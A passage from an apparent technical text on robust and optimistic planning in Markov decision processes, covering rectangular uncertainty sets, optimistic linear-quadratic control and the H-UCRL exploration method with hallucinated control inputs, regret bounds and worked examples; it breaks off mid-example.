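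### The same recursion with a maximum

For max-max, the inner minimum becomes a maximum:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big).$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that chooses both an action and that action's next-state distribution. In the example, the first action now scores 7.5 and the second 6.1.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, built their exploration algorithm UCRL2 on this recursion, which they called extended value iteration. UCRL2 maximises the average reward per step, so it uses the recursion without a discount factor. It puts a ball around each estimated distribution, with a radius proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations. State-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried therefore get inflated values, which lead the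 agent to try them. After $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states.

Max-max optimisation, which assumes the most favourable model in the set, is simpler than max-min in one respect. Grand-Clément points out that some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal for max-max, even if the set is coupled or non-convex. This is because the order of the two maxima can be swapped, and any fixed model has an optimal policy of this kind. Finding the most favourable model in a coupled set is still hard.

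### Linking the actions within a state

An s-rectangular set keeps the states independent but lets the data link the actions within a state. The recursion then becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where $P_s$ holds the next-state distributions of all actions in $s$. Each state now poses a small game, and the best move in a game may be to randomise.

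Suppose the values of both actions in a state depend on the same unknown probability $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Action 1 is worth $10p$ and action 2 is worth $6(1-p)$, so either action alone guarantees only 0. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.375 and action 2 otherwise, its expected value is $3.75p+3.75(1-p)=3.75$ for every $p$. An sa-rectangular set would let $p$ differ between the actions, which would reduce the guarantee to 0.

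Grand-Clément proves that the number of actions a policy needs to mix in each state is at most one more than the number of independent unknowns in $\mathcal P_s$. With a single unknown, the policy needs to mix at most two actions.

However, only a policy that randomises benefits from s-rectangularity. A deterministic policy uses one action per state, so links to the other actions don't affect its return, and its worst case is the same as in the larger sa-rectangular set. Randomising is unacceptable in some applications. Grand-Clément mentions health care, where it may be hard to explain why chance decides between treatments. If the final policy has to be deterministic, the sa-rectangular recursion gives the same answer with less computation.

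If an s-rectangular set is convex, the best stationary policy is also the best of all policies. If the set is not convex, the recursion still finds the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory may do better, as in the example with two models.

For a convex s-rectangular set, the order of the maximum and the minimum also makes no difference:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

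Some model in the set therefore has the max-min policy as one of its optimal policies. Even in a coupled set, the best return under any single plausible model is an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. If a computed guarantee equals this limit for one of the models, no policy can guarantee more.

### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

A coupled set can make the best decision in one state depend on what happens in another. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent makes one decision, in either state A or state B, and the same unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 applies in both. In A, the only sensible action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average. An agent that knows it will start in B should take the 0, because the gamble loses 1 on average if $p=0$.

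If it starts in A or B with equal probability, it should accept the gamble half the time. Its expected reward is then

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. The gamble pays off exactly when A does badly, so it works as insurance. Dynamic programming looks at B alone, assumes $p=0$ there and refuses the gamble. It then assumes $p=1$ in A, and reports a guarantee of 0.

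The recursion can be exact only if one model is the worst in every state at once, a condition that Grand-Clément and colleagues call simultaneous solvability. They prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming gives the correct worst case for every reward function. Grand-Clément's lecture notes extend this to choosing a policy. For a closed convex set, the robust recursion returns the correct optimum for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. The notes also show that s-rectangular sets are the only closed convex sets for which, whatever the rewards and discount factor, a single policy is best for all starting distributions. In the example, refusing the gamble is best if the agent always starts in A or always starts in B, but not if it may start in either. The proofs work even with $\gamma=0$,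 when only the first reward counts, so these results do not depend on a long horizon.

These theorems rule out coupled sets only when the recursion must work for every reward function. A designer who knows the reward function can look for a coupled set on which the recursion works for that function.

### What enlarging the set costs

The rectangular hull of a coupled set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Running the recursion on a coupled set computes the worst case over this hull, which can be far lower than the worst case over the coupled set itself. In the square of streets, the worst return fell from 2.91 to 1. According to Grand-Clément, planning over the hull is equivalent to planning for a world whose transition probabilities may change at every step, within the coupled set, after the agent's current state is known. This suits an environment that drifts, but it is a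 poor description of a fixed environment about which the agent lacks data.

Kumar and colleagues measure the enlargement by volume. They start from a Euclidean ball around the whole estimated transition table and show that the ball's share of its hull's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of states. In 10 dimensions, for example, a ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. Most of the hull consists of corners where every estimate is badly wrong at once, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

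Volume overstates the loss in return, though, because the worst case depends on how far the set extends in harmful directions. Suppose there are two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the estimated probability that the next state is the rewarding one is 0.5 from either state. An agent that starts in the rewarding state expects a return of 5.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the table can have a total Euclidean error of 0.1, the worst model spreads this error almost evenly and lowers the probability to about 0.45 in both states, which reduces the return to 5.05. The hull allows the full error of 0.1 in each state separately, so the probability falls to 0.43 and the return to 4.86.

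The loss is 0.64 instead of 0.45, larger by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. With $n$ equally important states and small errors, the factor is about $\sqrt n$, so the loss is ten times as large for 100 states. This increase is serious but not exponential in $n$.

The alternative is to keep the ball and solve the coupled problem directly. Kumar and colleagues observe that a ball around the whole table is a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the state-action pairs. The max-min problem is easy to solve over any one of these sets, but there are infinitely many of them. In each set, the worst model has the form $\hat P-bk^\top$, where $b_{s,a}$ is the size of the error at a state-action pair. The vector $k$, whose entries sum to zero, is the direction in which probability shifts between next states, and it is the same for every pair.

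For a fixed policy with return $R(\pi,\hat P)$ under the estimate, this leads to the dual formulation

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,\hat P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

All quantities on the right come from the estimated model. The vector $v$ contains the values of the states, $d$ contains the discounted number of visits to each state, and $b^\pi$ is the average of the errors over the policy's actions. The numerator is the value lost per unit of shifted probability, times the total shift that the agent encounters. The denominator accounts for how shifting probability also changes how often the agent returns to the affected states. Its term $v_b$ is the discounted total of errors that the agent will encounter from each state.

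The formula replaces a search over complete tables with a search over $b$ and $k$. With either one fixed, the other is easy to optimise, because the fraction is then a ratio of two linear expressions over a convex set. The joint problem is not convex, so optimising them in turn may stop at a local optimum and overstate the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2025 that their algorithm clearly outperforms brute-force search, but that comparison does not prove that it finds the global optimum.

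A different compromise limits how often the world may depart from the estimate. In the model known as "lightning does not strike twice", the transition probabilities can leave $\hat P$ at most $k$ times along a trajectory. With $j$ departures left, the value satisfies

$$V_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[r+\gamma V_j(s')\big],\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_p\big[r+\gamma V_{j-1}(s')\big]\Big\},$$

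and $V_0$ is the ordinary value under $\hat P$. This is exact dynamic programming on a table $k+1$ times as large. But the agent has to know how many departures have already occurred, and as Grand-Clément points out, it normally sees only the next state, not the distribution behind it. The model also fits occasional disturbances better than a lack of data, since an estimate that is wrong in some state is wrong on every visit.

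### Choosing among policies with equal worst cases

A pessimistic set of models often gives several policies the same worst-case return. Suppose one route always returns 5, while another returns 5 if a lift is broken and 9 if it works. Max-min ranks the routes equally, although the second is never worse and is better when the lift works. Robust value iteration may output either, depending on how the code breaks ties.

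*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing among policies that tie for the highest worst-case return, so it doesn't lower that return. One policy dominates another if it returns at least as much under every plausible model and more under at least one. The rule is to choose a policy that no other policy dominates. The paper proves that such a policy always exists and gives an algorithm for finding one that adds little computation to robust value iteration.

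However, best-effort selection cannot always separate tied policies. In the two-action example, where choosing a model separately for each action lowered every guarantee to 0, it eliminates no stationary policy, because for any two of them, each does better than the other under some model. Best-effort selection therefore corrects careless tie-breaking, but it cannot recover the information lost when the set of models was enlarged.

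### Factored sets

Some coupled sets do allow dynamic programming, provided that the rewards cooperate. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write every next-state distribution as a mixture of a few shared distributions, or factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i .$$

The mixing weights $u_{s,a}$ are known and the factors $w_i$ are uncertain. Each factor varies independently of the others, and the resulting set is called r-rectangular, where $r$ is the number of factors. Transitions out of different states are coupled, because changing one factor changes the transitions out of every state that uses it. If there is only one factor, all states have the same next-state distribution.

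For these sets, Goyal and Grand-Clement give an efficient algorithm for an optimal robust policy and prove that this policy can be deterministic. The result relies on their rewards depending only on the current state and action. The worst choice of a factor is then the one with the lowest expected next value, $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')$. This expression does not depend on the current state or action, so the same choice is worst in every state. One model is therefore the worst everywhere, and the recursion is exact.

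If the reward depends on the next state, each pair evaluates a factor using $r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ instead, and the worst factor may differ between states. Grand-Clément proves in lecture notes dated November 2026 that evaluating a single policy can then be NP-hard even with one factor. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at least $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another (a clique).

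In the construction, the agent has one action and moves at every step to a vertex drawn from the same unknown distribution $p$. It earns 0 if the new vertex is a neighbour of the old one and 1 otherwise, including when it draws the same vertex twice. The first move, from a separate starting state, earns nothing. Let $M$ be the matrix that has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the discounted return works out as

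$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,(1-p^\top M p)=1-p^\top M p .$$

Motzkin and Straus proved that the largest value of $p^\top Mp$ is $1-1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique. The worst return is therefore $1/\omega$, so a fast method for computing it would also give the size of the largest clique. In a square without diagonals, the largest clique has two vertices and the worst return is $\tfrac12$. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle and lowers the worst return to $\tfrac13$, which is reached when $p$ is uniform on the triangle.

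These are lecture notes, not a journal article, and their author credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof is short and rests on a standard theorem, so a reader can check it by hand. It is consistent with the 2018 result, which covers only rewards that do not depend on the next state, and it shows that this restriction is necessary unless P = NP.

For a known model, the restriction would be harmless, because one can replace each reward with its expectation. But when a factor is uncertain, the expected reward depends on $p$, and multiplying it by the probability of being in the state produces the quadratic term. Storing the previous state inside the new one does not help, because transitions out of different states then lead to different copies and no longer share a factor.

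Factored sets are no less pessimistic than their rectangular hulls in the cases where they are tractable. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a factored set and its hull give every stationary policy the same worst case when rewards do not depend on the next state. This qualifies a 2018 experimental finding by Goyal and Grand-Clement that policies planned for factored sets had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies planned for s-rectangular sets. The rectangular sets they compared cannot have been the hulls of the factored sets, so the gain must come from how they constructed and sized the sets. Factors are still useful for building a smaller set from data that share a common cause, but a designer can then solve the hull of that set.

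In the clique example, however, the hull loses information. Each vertex of the square can now have its own distribution, so every transition in the worst model goes to a neighbour and the return falls from $\tfrac12$ to 0.

### Linear dynamics with quadratic cost

Linear-quadratic control is an important case with continuous states in which max-max over a coupled set can be solved efficiently. The next state is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{noise}$, where $u_t$ is the control. Each step has cost $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, and the aim is to minimise the average cost. If $A$ and $B$ are known, solving one matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives the best controller, which is a linear rule $u=Kx$.

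If the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown, the plausible set is a confidence ellipsoid around the regression estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, and it is coupled because the same matrices apply in every state. An optimistic agent must search the ellipsoid for the matrices with the lowest achievable cost, and this search is not convex.

Abeille and Lazaric (2020), in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation*, adapt the idea of extended value iteration. They give the agent a second control variable $w$ that stands for the error of the estimate:

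$$x_{t+1}=\hat Ax_t+\hat Bu_t+w_t+\text{noise}.$$

Choosing $w$ amounts to choosing the dynamics. Let $z=(x,u)$, and let $\Lambda$ and $\rho$ be the ellipsoid's matrix and size. Any plausible pair of matrices produces an error $w$ that satisfies $\|w\|^2\le\rho\,z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z$. Abeille and Lazaric require this bound to hold only on average along the trajectory. This is a relaxation because a $w$ that satisfies the average bound need not correspond to any single pair of matrices in the ellipsoid.

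They then move the constraint into the cost, with a multiplier $\mu\ge0$ as the price of breaking it:

$$x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru+\mu\big(\|w\|^2-\rho\,z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z\big).$$

This is still quadratic, so for each fixed $\mu$ the problem is ordinary linear-quadratic control with a longer control vector, and one Riccati equation solves it. The resulting cost is a lower bound on the constrained optimum. Abeille and Lazaric prove strong duality, meaning that the best such bound equals the optimum, which is not guaranteed for a non-convex problem. The bound is a concave function of the single number $\mu$, so a bisection search can find a controller within $\epsilon$ of the optimum by solving only $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ Riccati equations.

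A system with one state variable and no ordinary control illustrates the search. Let $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+w_t+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1 and the cost is $x^2$. If the true coefficient lies within 0.1 of the estimate, 0.5, the most favourable coefficient is 0.4. Its average cost is $1/(1-0.4^2)=1.19$, compared with 1.33 for the estimated coefficient.

| Multiplier $\mu$ | Best choice of $w$ | Lower bound on the cost | Within the error budget? |
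|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.26x$ | 1.12 | No |
| 4.76 | $-0.10x$ | 1.19 | Yes, exactly |
| 10 | $-0.05x$ | 1.16 | Yes, with room to spare |

At $\mu=1$ the penalty on error is too small and the solution uses more error than is permitted, so the search raises $\mu$. At $\mu=10$ the penalty is too large, so the search lowers it. At $\mu=4.76$ the solution uses exactly the permitted error, and $w=-0.10x$ turns the coefficient 0.5 into 0.4. The relaxation is exact in this example. In general it may make the agent more optimistic than the ellipsoid justifies, but Abeille and Lazaric prove that the regret still grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

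Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019), in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret*, reach the same rate by a different relaxation. They optimise over the long-run covariance matrix of states and controls, because the average cost is linear in this matrix. They relax the equation that relates the matrix to the dynamics by an amount that reflects the uncertainty. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that general-purpose solvers can solve in polynomial time, and the controller is computed from its solution. But the method first needs a warm-up phase, whose length grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, to obtain a sufficiently accurate estimate. It also has to optimise over a full matrix, whereas Abeille and Lazaric search over one number.

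Either method helps less in practice than the theory suggests, because greedy exploitation is also provably good enough in this setting. The extra control variable is more transferable, since it also works as a hallucinated control input for nonlinear dynamics, but the enlarged problem can then no longer be solved with a Riccati equation.

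## Exploring with hallucinated control inputs

Adding a second control variable made optimistic linear-quadratic control solvable, and the same technique works for nonlinear dynamics. In 2020, Curi and colleagues used it in an exploration algorithm called H-UCRL (hallucinated upper confidence reinforcement learning). The algorithm adds imaginary control inputs that shift the predicted next state within the model's error band. This turns the max-max problem into ordinary planning with one known model that has more controls.

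### From a set of models to a second policy

Let the state have $p$ coordinates and the action $q$. With the epistemic standard deviations on the diagonal of a matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$, H-UCRL writes every dynamics model in the band around the mean prediction $\mu(s,a)$ as

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),\qquad \eta(s,a)\in[-1,1]^p .$$

This rewriting loses nothing. For any function $\tilde f$ in the band, one can set $\eta_i=(\tilde f_i-\mu_i)/(\beta\sigma_i)$, which lies between $-1$ and 1 because $\tilde f_i$ is never more than $\beta\sigma_i$ away from $\mu_i$. Conversely, every choice of $\eta$ gives a function inside the band. Choosing a model therefore amounts to choosing $\eta$, and for episodes of $N$ steps the max-max problem becomes

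$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\eta}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} r(s_n,a_n)\Big],\qquad s_{n+1}=\mu(s_n,a_n)+\beta\,\Sigma(s_n,a_n)\,\eta(s_n)+\omega_n,$$

with $a_n=\pi(s_n)$ and random noise $\omega_n$. Since the policy already determines the action from the state, $\eta$ needs only the state as its input. It is a second policy, and the two together form one policy with $q+p$ outputs.

The imaginary inputs act only on the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the simulation still draws the noise $\omega_n$ at random.

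Learning follows the usual loop, except that the agent optimises $\pi$ and $\eta$ together for the highest return in simulation and runs only $\pi$ in the real environment. Any method that finds good policies for a known simulator can carry out the joint optimisation. For example, a standard policy-search algorithm can use simulated episodes to train a neural network with $q+p$ outputs that represents both policies. A planner can also search over short sequences of real and imaginary inputs, execute the first real action, and search again from the state it reaches.

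Earlier work had used parts of this idea. *Optimism-driven exploration for nonlinear systems* (Moldovan, Levine et al., 2015) introduced such an auxiliary function as a heuristic. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Parametrized Physical Models and Optimism-Driven Exploration* (Xie, Patil et al., 2015) planned robot movements under an optimistic model. The model was fitted by least squares, using features derived from the number of links in the robot and how they are connected.

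Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, proposed GP-UCRL, which puts confidence bands around Gaussian-process estimates of both the dynamics and the reward and follows the max-max policy. They proved a regret bound but noted that computing this policy is not tractable in general, and they left designing planners for continuous states and actions to others.

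GP-UCRL is hard to implement partly because it places an extra condition on its plausible set. The set contains only models whose best achievable return changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the mean next state, for a known constant $L$. Checking this for a candidate model requires solving the model first. The condition also links distant states, so choosing $\eta$ freely in each state may violate it. H-UCRL drops the condition, which makes the problem practical but weakens the regret bound.

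### A two-step example

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and makes two moves, choosing an action between $-1$ and 1 each time. The mean prediction for the next state is $s+a$, and the band extends 0.3 to either side of it for every state and action. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its final position is at least 2.5, and loses 0.2 for each unit of action.

Under the mean model, the agent can get no further than 2.0. Every push incurs a penalty and earns no reward, so the greedy agent stays at 0, with a predicted return of 0. It will do the same in the next episode, because standing still produces no data about pushing.

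The optimistic agent plans with

$$s_{n+1}=s_n+a_n+0.3\,\eta_n .$$

If it sets both $a$ and $\eta$ to 1 in each step, it expects to reach 1.3 and then 2.6. The reward of 1 minus 0.4 for the two pushes gives an expected return of 0.6. (The exact optimum stops at 2.5 and saves a tenth of a unit of action, for a return of 0.62.)

In the real environment, the agent can only push. If each push carries it 0.3 further than the mean model predicts, it ends at 2.6 and earns the 0.6 it expected. The greedy agent would have missed this return in every episode.

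If the mean model is right, the first push takes the agent to 1.0 instead of 1.3. From there, a second push would reach only 2.3 even under the most favourable model. A policy that is optimal in every state therefore stops pushing and loses 0.2, whereas an agent that sticks to its original plan pushes again and loses 0.4. A neural network trained only on optimistic simulations may also push again, because its training included few states near 1.0.

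Either way, the agent has data on pushing. If the data confirm the mean prediction and shrink the band below 0.25, the most favourable model can no longer reach 2.5, and the agent stays at 0 from then on. The agent loses at most 0.4 from a failed attempt, but about 0.6 in every future episode if it misses an opportunity.

### What the agent gains and loses

The band is sa-rectangular, so the hardness proof for coupled sets does not apply to it. The remaining difficulty is planning with one known nonlinear model. This problem is non-convex, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it, though only approximately.

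However, the band is usually larger than the set of models that the data support. Suppose the error in the mean prediction comes from a steady wind that adds the same unknown amount $e$, between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, to every move. The agent must now reach 1.3 with its first move and return to 0 with its second. A steady wind strong enough to carry it to 1.3 also slows its return, so it only gets back to 0.6. But the hallucinated inputs can supply a tailwind in both directions, so the agent plans for a reward that it couldn't get under any steady wind.

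Smooth functions raise the same problem. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby states have similar errors, which determines how much the band narrows after each observation. Within the band, however, $\eta$ may jump from 1 to $-1$ between two almost identical states. H-UCRL therefore represents the band exactly, but the band is a relaxation of the set of smooth functions that fit the data. The argument for optimism still holds because the true dynamics remain in the band. However, the agent needs more trials, since it has to test possibilities that a more careful analysis of the same data would have excluded.

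Some planners relax the problem further by choosing a separate $\eta$ for each time step instead of for each state. The same action in the same state may then lead to different simulated outcomes at different times, which cannot happen in a fixed environment without noise.

Curi's thesis describes the method as accepting more action dimensions in exchange for a problem that standard algorithms can handle. The usual version of Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 observed coordinates and 6 motors, so the planner chooses 23 inputs per step instead of 6. With only three values per input, a single step would have about $9\times10^{10}$ combinations instead of 729. Gradient-based methods work better with many inputs than grids or random search do, but they can stop at a local optimum.

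If the planner's policy falls short of the optimistic optimum by $\epsilon_t$ in episode $t$, the regret bound for that episode rises by $\epsilon_t$. Chowdhury and Gopalan suggest a planner whose error falls as $\sqrt{N/t}$. Over $T$ episodes, these errors add up to at most $2\sqrt{NT}$, which is 200 for $N = 20$ steps and $T = 500$ episodes. A planner with an error of 1 in every episode would add 500, and its average error would never fall.

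One version of H-UCRL takes less computation and needs no second policy. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses this version as a baseline, with a sampling procedure from a 2022 paper by Sessa and coauthors. At each simulated step, the procedure draws several values of $\eta$ at random, computes the next state for each, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It assumes a known reward function, although the 2024 paper also tests a variant with a learned reward.

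This shortcut is optimistic only about the next reward, which matters when rewards come late. In the two-step example, the state reached after the first step carries no reward, so the selection cannot favour 1.3 over 0.7. If it picks at random, a full push has only a one-in-six chance of taking the agent to 1.2 or beyond, from where it can reach 2.5. The expected return of trying is then about $-0.07$, so the agent stays at 0, as it would with greedy planning.

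Random draws also become less effective as the number of state coordinates grows. The chance that all coordinates of $\eta$ exceed 0.8 is one in ten for one coordinate and one in $10^{10}$ for ten. H-UCRL may therefore do badly in a comparison because the experiment only sampled $\eta$ step by step instead of optimising it over the whole episode.

### The regret bound

Curi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of H-UCRL after $T$ episodes satisfies

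$$R_T\ \le\ C\,(L_\sigma\,\beta_{T-1})^N\,\sqrt{T\,I_T}.$$

Here $L_\sigma$ bounds how fast the epistemic standard deviation can change across states and actions, and $C$ contains factors that do not depend on the number of episodes. $I_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. It is the largest total of squared epistemic standard deviations that the agent could encounter in $T$ episodes, so it grows slowly if each observation reduces the uncertainty at many other points.

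The theorem requires a calibrated model. It also requires the true dynamics, the reward and all policies under consideration to be Lipschitz continuous, which means a small change in input cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in output. It further assumes that the agent solves the optimistic planning problem exactly.

The exponent $N$ comes from comparing two trajectories. Suppose the policy runs once in the real environment and once in the optimistic simulation, with the same noise, and let $d_n$ be the distance between the two states after $n$ steps. Two effects enlarge this distance. The true dynamics can magnify an existing difference by a factor of up to $L_f$, and the optimistic model can differ from the true one by up to $2\beta\sigma$ at the simulated state. But only visits to real states produce data, so the proof has to express everything in terms of the uncertainty at the real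 state $s_n$. For one state coordinate, with the policy's reactions already included in $L_f$ and $L_\sigma$, this gives

$$d_{n+1}\ \le\ (L_f+2\beta L_\sigma)\,d_n+2\beta\,\sigma(s_n).$$

Each step may thus multiply the distance by $L_f+2\beta L_\sigma$, and these factors compound over an episode. The short form $(L_\sigma\beta)^N$ treats $L_f$ and the factor 2 as constants.

For $L_\sigma=1$, $\beta=2$ and $N=20$, the short form gives $2^{20}$, or about a million. With $L_f=1$, the factor in the inequality is 5 instead of 2, and $5^{20}$ is about $10^{14}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of a 20-step episode is at most 20. Even with the smaller factor of about a million, and with $C$ and $I_T$ both set to 1, the theorem's bound on average regret drops below 20 only after about 2.7 billion episodes. The theorem shows that average regret eventually falls to zero under suitable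 conditions, but it does not give a practical estimate of how many episodes are needed.

Real trajectories need not separate at this rate. In the two-step example, the band has the same width everywhere, so $L_\sigma=0$. The gap between the optimistic and the mean prediction therefore grows only additively, from 0.3 to 0.6. A policy that steers the system back towards a target can shrink the gap.

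The regret bound also depends on how fast $\beta$ grows. For Gaussian processes, the proven formula for $\beta$ grows with the square root of the information gain, which is the most that can be learned about the unknown function from a given number of noisy observations. With a squared exponential kernel, which suits very smooth functions, the information gain grows only as a power of $\ln T$. Then $\beta^N$ is also a power of $\ln T$, and although that power is large, $\sqrt T$ eventually grows faster, so the average regret per episode approaches zero. For rougher functions, the information gain may grow as $T^a$, and the bound then grows more slowly than $T$ only if $a(N+1)<1$. For 20 steps, $a$ must be below 0.048.

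The bound for GP-UCRL has a constant $L$ in place of this power. $L$ is the sensitivity of later returns to the next state, and it multiplies the dynamics term only once, but it can itself grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the system doubles every deviation at each step, the agent cannot correct it, and the reward is the position after 20 steps. An error in the first step then grows by a factor of $2^{19}$, about 524,000. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that a suitable $L$ is known in advance, whereas H-UCRL derives its factor from weaker assumptions about the dynamics.

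Random noise in the environment allows a better bound. Suppose that every step adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $\nu$ and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Moving the mean of the next state by a distance $x$ changes the probability of any event by at most $0.4\,x/\nu$, and so changes the expected later return by at most $0.4\,Nx/\nu$. Since the optimistic and the true prediction differ by at most $2\beta\sigma$, each step adds at most

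$$\frac{0.8\,N\beta\,\sigma(s_n)}{\nu}$$

to the amount by which the agent overestimates its return. These contributions add up along the real trajectory and do not multiply one another. With $N=20$, $\beta=2$ and $\nu=0.1$, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is 320. Every model in the band then also meets the condition of GP-UCRL automatically, with $L$ at about 80. The argument fails for systems with little or no noise, because the factor grows without limit as $\nu$ approaches zero.

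Exponential growth may not always be avoidable. For controlled diffusions, which are noisy continuous-time systems, *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) reports that an exponential dependence on the horizon matches a lower bound in its general setting, which differs from H-UCRL's.

### The experiments of 2020

In their experiments, Curi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks and used the disagreement between the networks as $\sigma$. Such an ensemble is not provably calibrated, so the regret bound does not cover these runs. They compared H-UCRL with greedy exploitation and with Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling plans each episode for one randomly chosen member of the ensemble, so it has only five models to explore with. They averaged the results over five random seeds and varied the penalty on actions.

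On the pendulum, all three methods learned the swing-up equally well when actions carried no penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, greedy exploitation succeeded on only some seeds, and at 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The greedy agent does better without a penalty because its mean model then predicts no loss from acting, so it may push by chance and discover something.

Greedy exploitation and Thompson sampling did as well as the optimistic H-UCRL on Reacher and Pusher, where a simulated robot arm has to reach a target or push an object towards one. These tasks reward every bit of progress, so an agent that follows its average prediction already moves towards the states it needs data about.

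On Half-Cheetah, where reward increases with running speed, H-UCRL learned faster than the other two at every action penalty, including zero. Its lead grew as the penalty increased. Since running requires coordinating several joints, an agent can converge to a poor gait even without a penalty.

Five seeds are few, especially at the intermediate penalty, where the greedy agent's results varied widely. H-UCRL also had more inputs to optimise, so the experiments changed the planning problem as well as the exploration strategy. The pattern across tasks still makes sense, and it suggests a quick check of the best policy under the mean model before adopting the method. If that policy already visits informative states, hallucinated inputs mainly add computation. They may justify the extra computation if the policy does nothing or repeats what the agent has done before.

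### Many agents and other extensions

The number of hallucinated inputs could grow quickly with the number of agents, because the model has to predict each agent's next state. *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this for large populations of identical agents. In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the distribution of the others' states rather than to particular individuals, so it is enough to model one representative agent.

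M3-UCRL searches for the policy and plausible model that together give the highest return, which the paper acknowledges is intractable in most cases. It therefore uses the same formula as H-UCRL, with an $\eta$ that can also depend on the population's distribution, and finds the policy by gradient-based optimisation. For 100 agents with two state coordinates each, a joint model would need 200 hallucinated inputs, while the mean-field model needs two. This reduction requires the agents to be interchangeable, so it would not apply to a mixed fleet of lorries and bicycles.

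*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) describes H-MARL, a 2022 method by Sessa and coauthors that extends hallucinated inputs to games between several learners with different goals. The method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no agent can do better for itself by deciding in advance to ignore its part.

The same paper describes work from 2024 that started H-UCRL from a model that had already learned from related tasks, which made exploration more data-efficient. The paper's own method takes only the general idea of optimism from H-UCRL. It widens the range of environments it simulates instead of optimising over a confidence band, so it has no comparable guarantee.

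All these methods use the hallucinated inputs to raise the predicted return. The inputs can also lower it, and *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one set of inputs for the best case and another for the worst.

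## Planning for the worst case with a hallucinated adversary

Changing one sign turns the imaginary inputs of H-UCRL against the agent. The policy $\pi$ still maximises the return, while $\eta$ now picks the dynamics inside the error band that make it as low as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\eta\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}r(s_n,a_n)\Big],\qquad s_{n+1}=\mu(s_n,a_n)+\beta\,\Sigma(s_n,a_n)\,\eta(s_n,a_n)+\omega_n .$$

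For a fixed policy this is still ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\eta$ as the only learner and $-r$ as its reward. Curi notes that this changes once the policy is also trained, because one set of inputs then maximises what the other minimises. The problem is then a zero-sum game. Since the band is sa-rectangular, robust value iteration would solve this game exactly if there were finitely many states, but with continuous states and neural networks, solving the game becomes the obstacle.

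### Why the agent must be able to react

How much harm $\eta$ can do depends on what the agent observes between its moves. In a variant of the earlier two-step example, the dynamics are still $s_{n+1}=s_n+a_n+0.3\,\eta_n$, and the agent starts at 0 with actions between $-1$ and 1. It must now finish between 1.2 and 2, whatever $\eta$ does.

The two errors can add up to 0.6 in either direction. If the agent fixes both actions in advance, no sequence is guaranteed to work, because the actions must sum to at least 1.8 to be sure of reaching 1.2 and to at most 1.4 to be sure of not passing 2.

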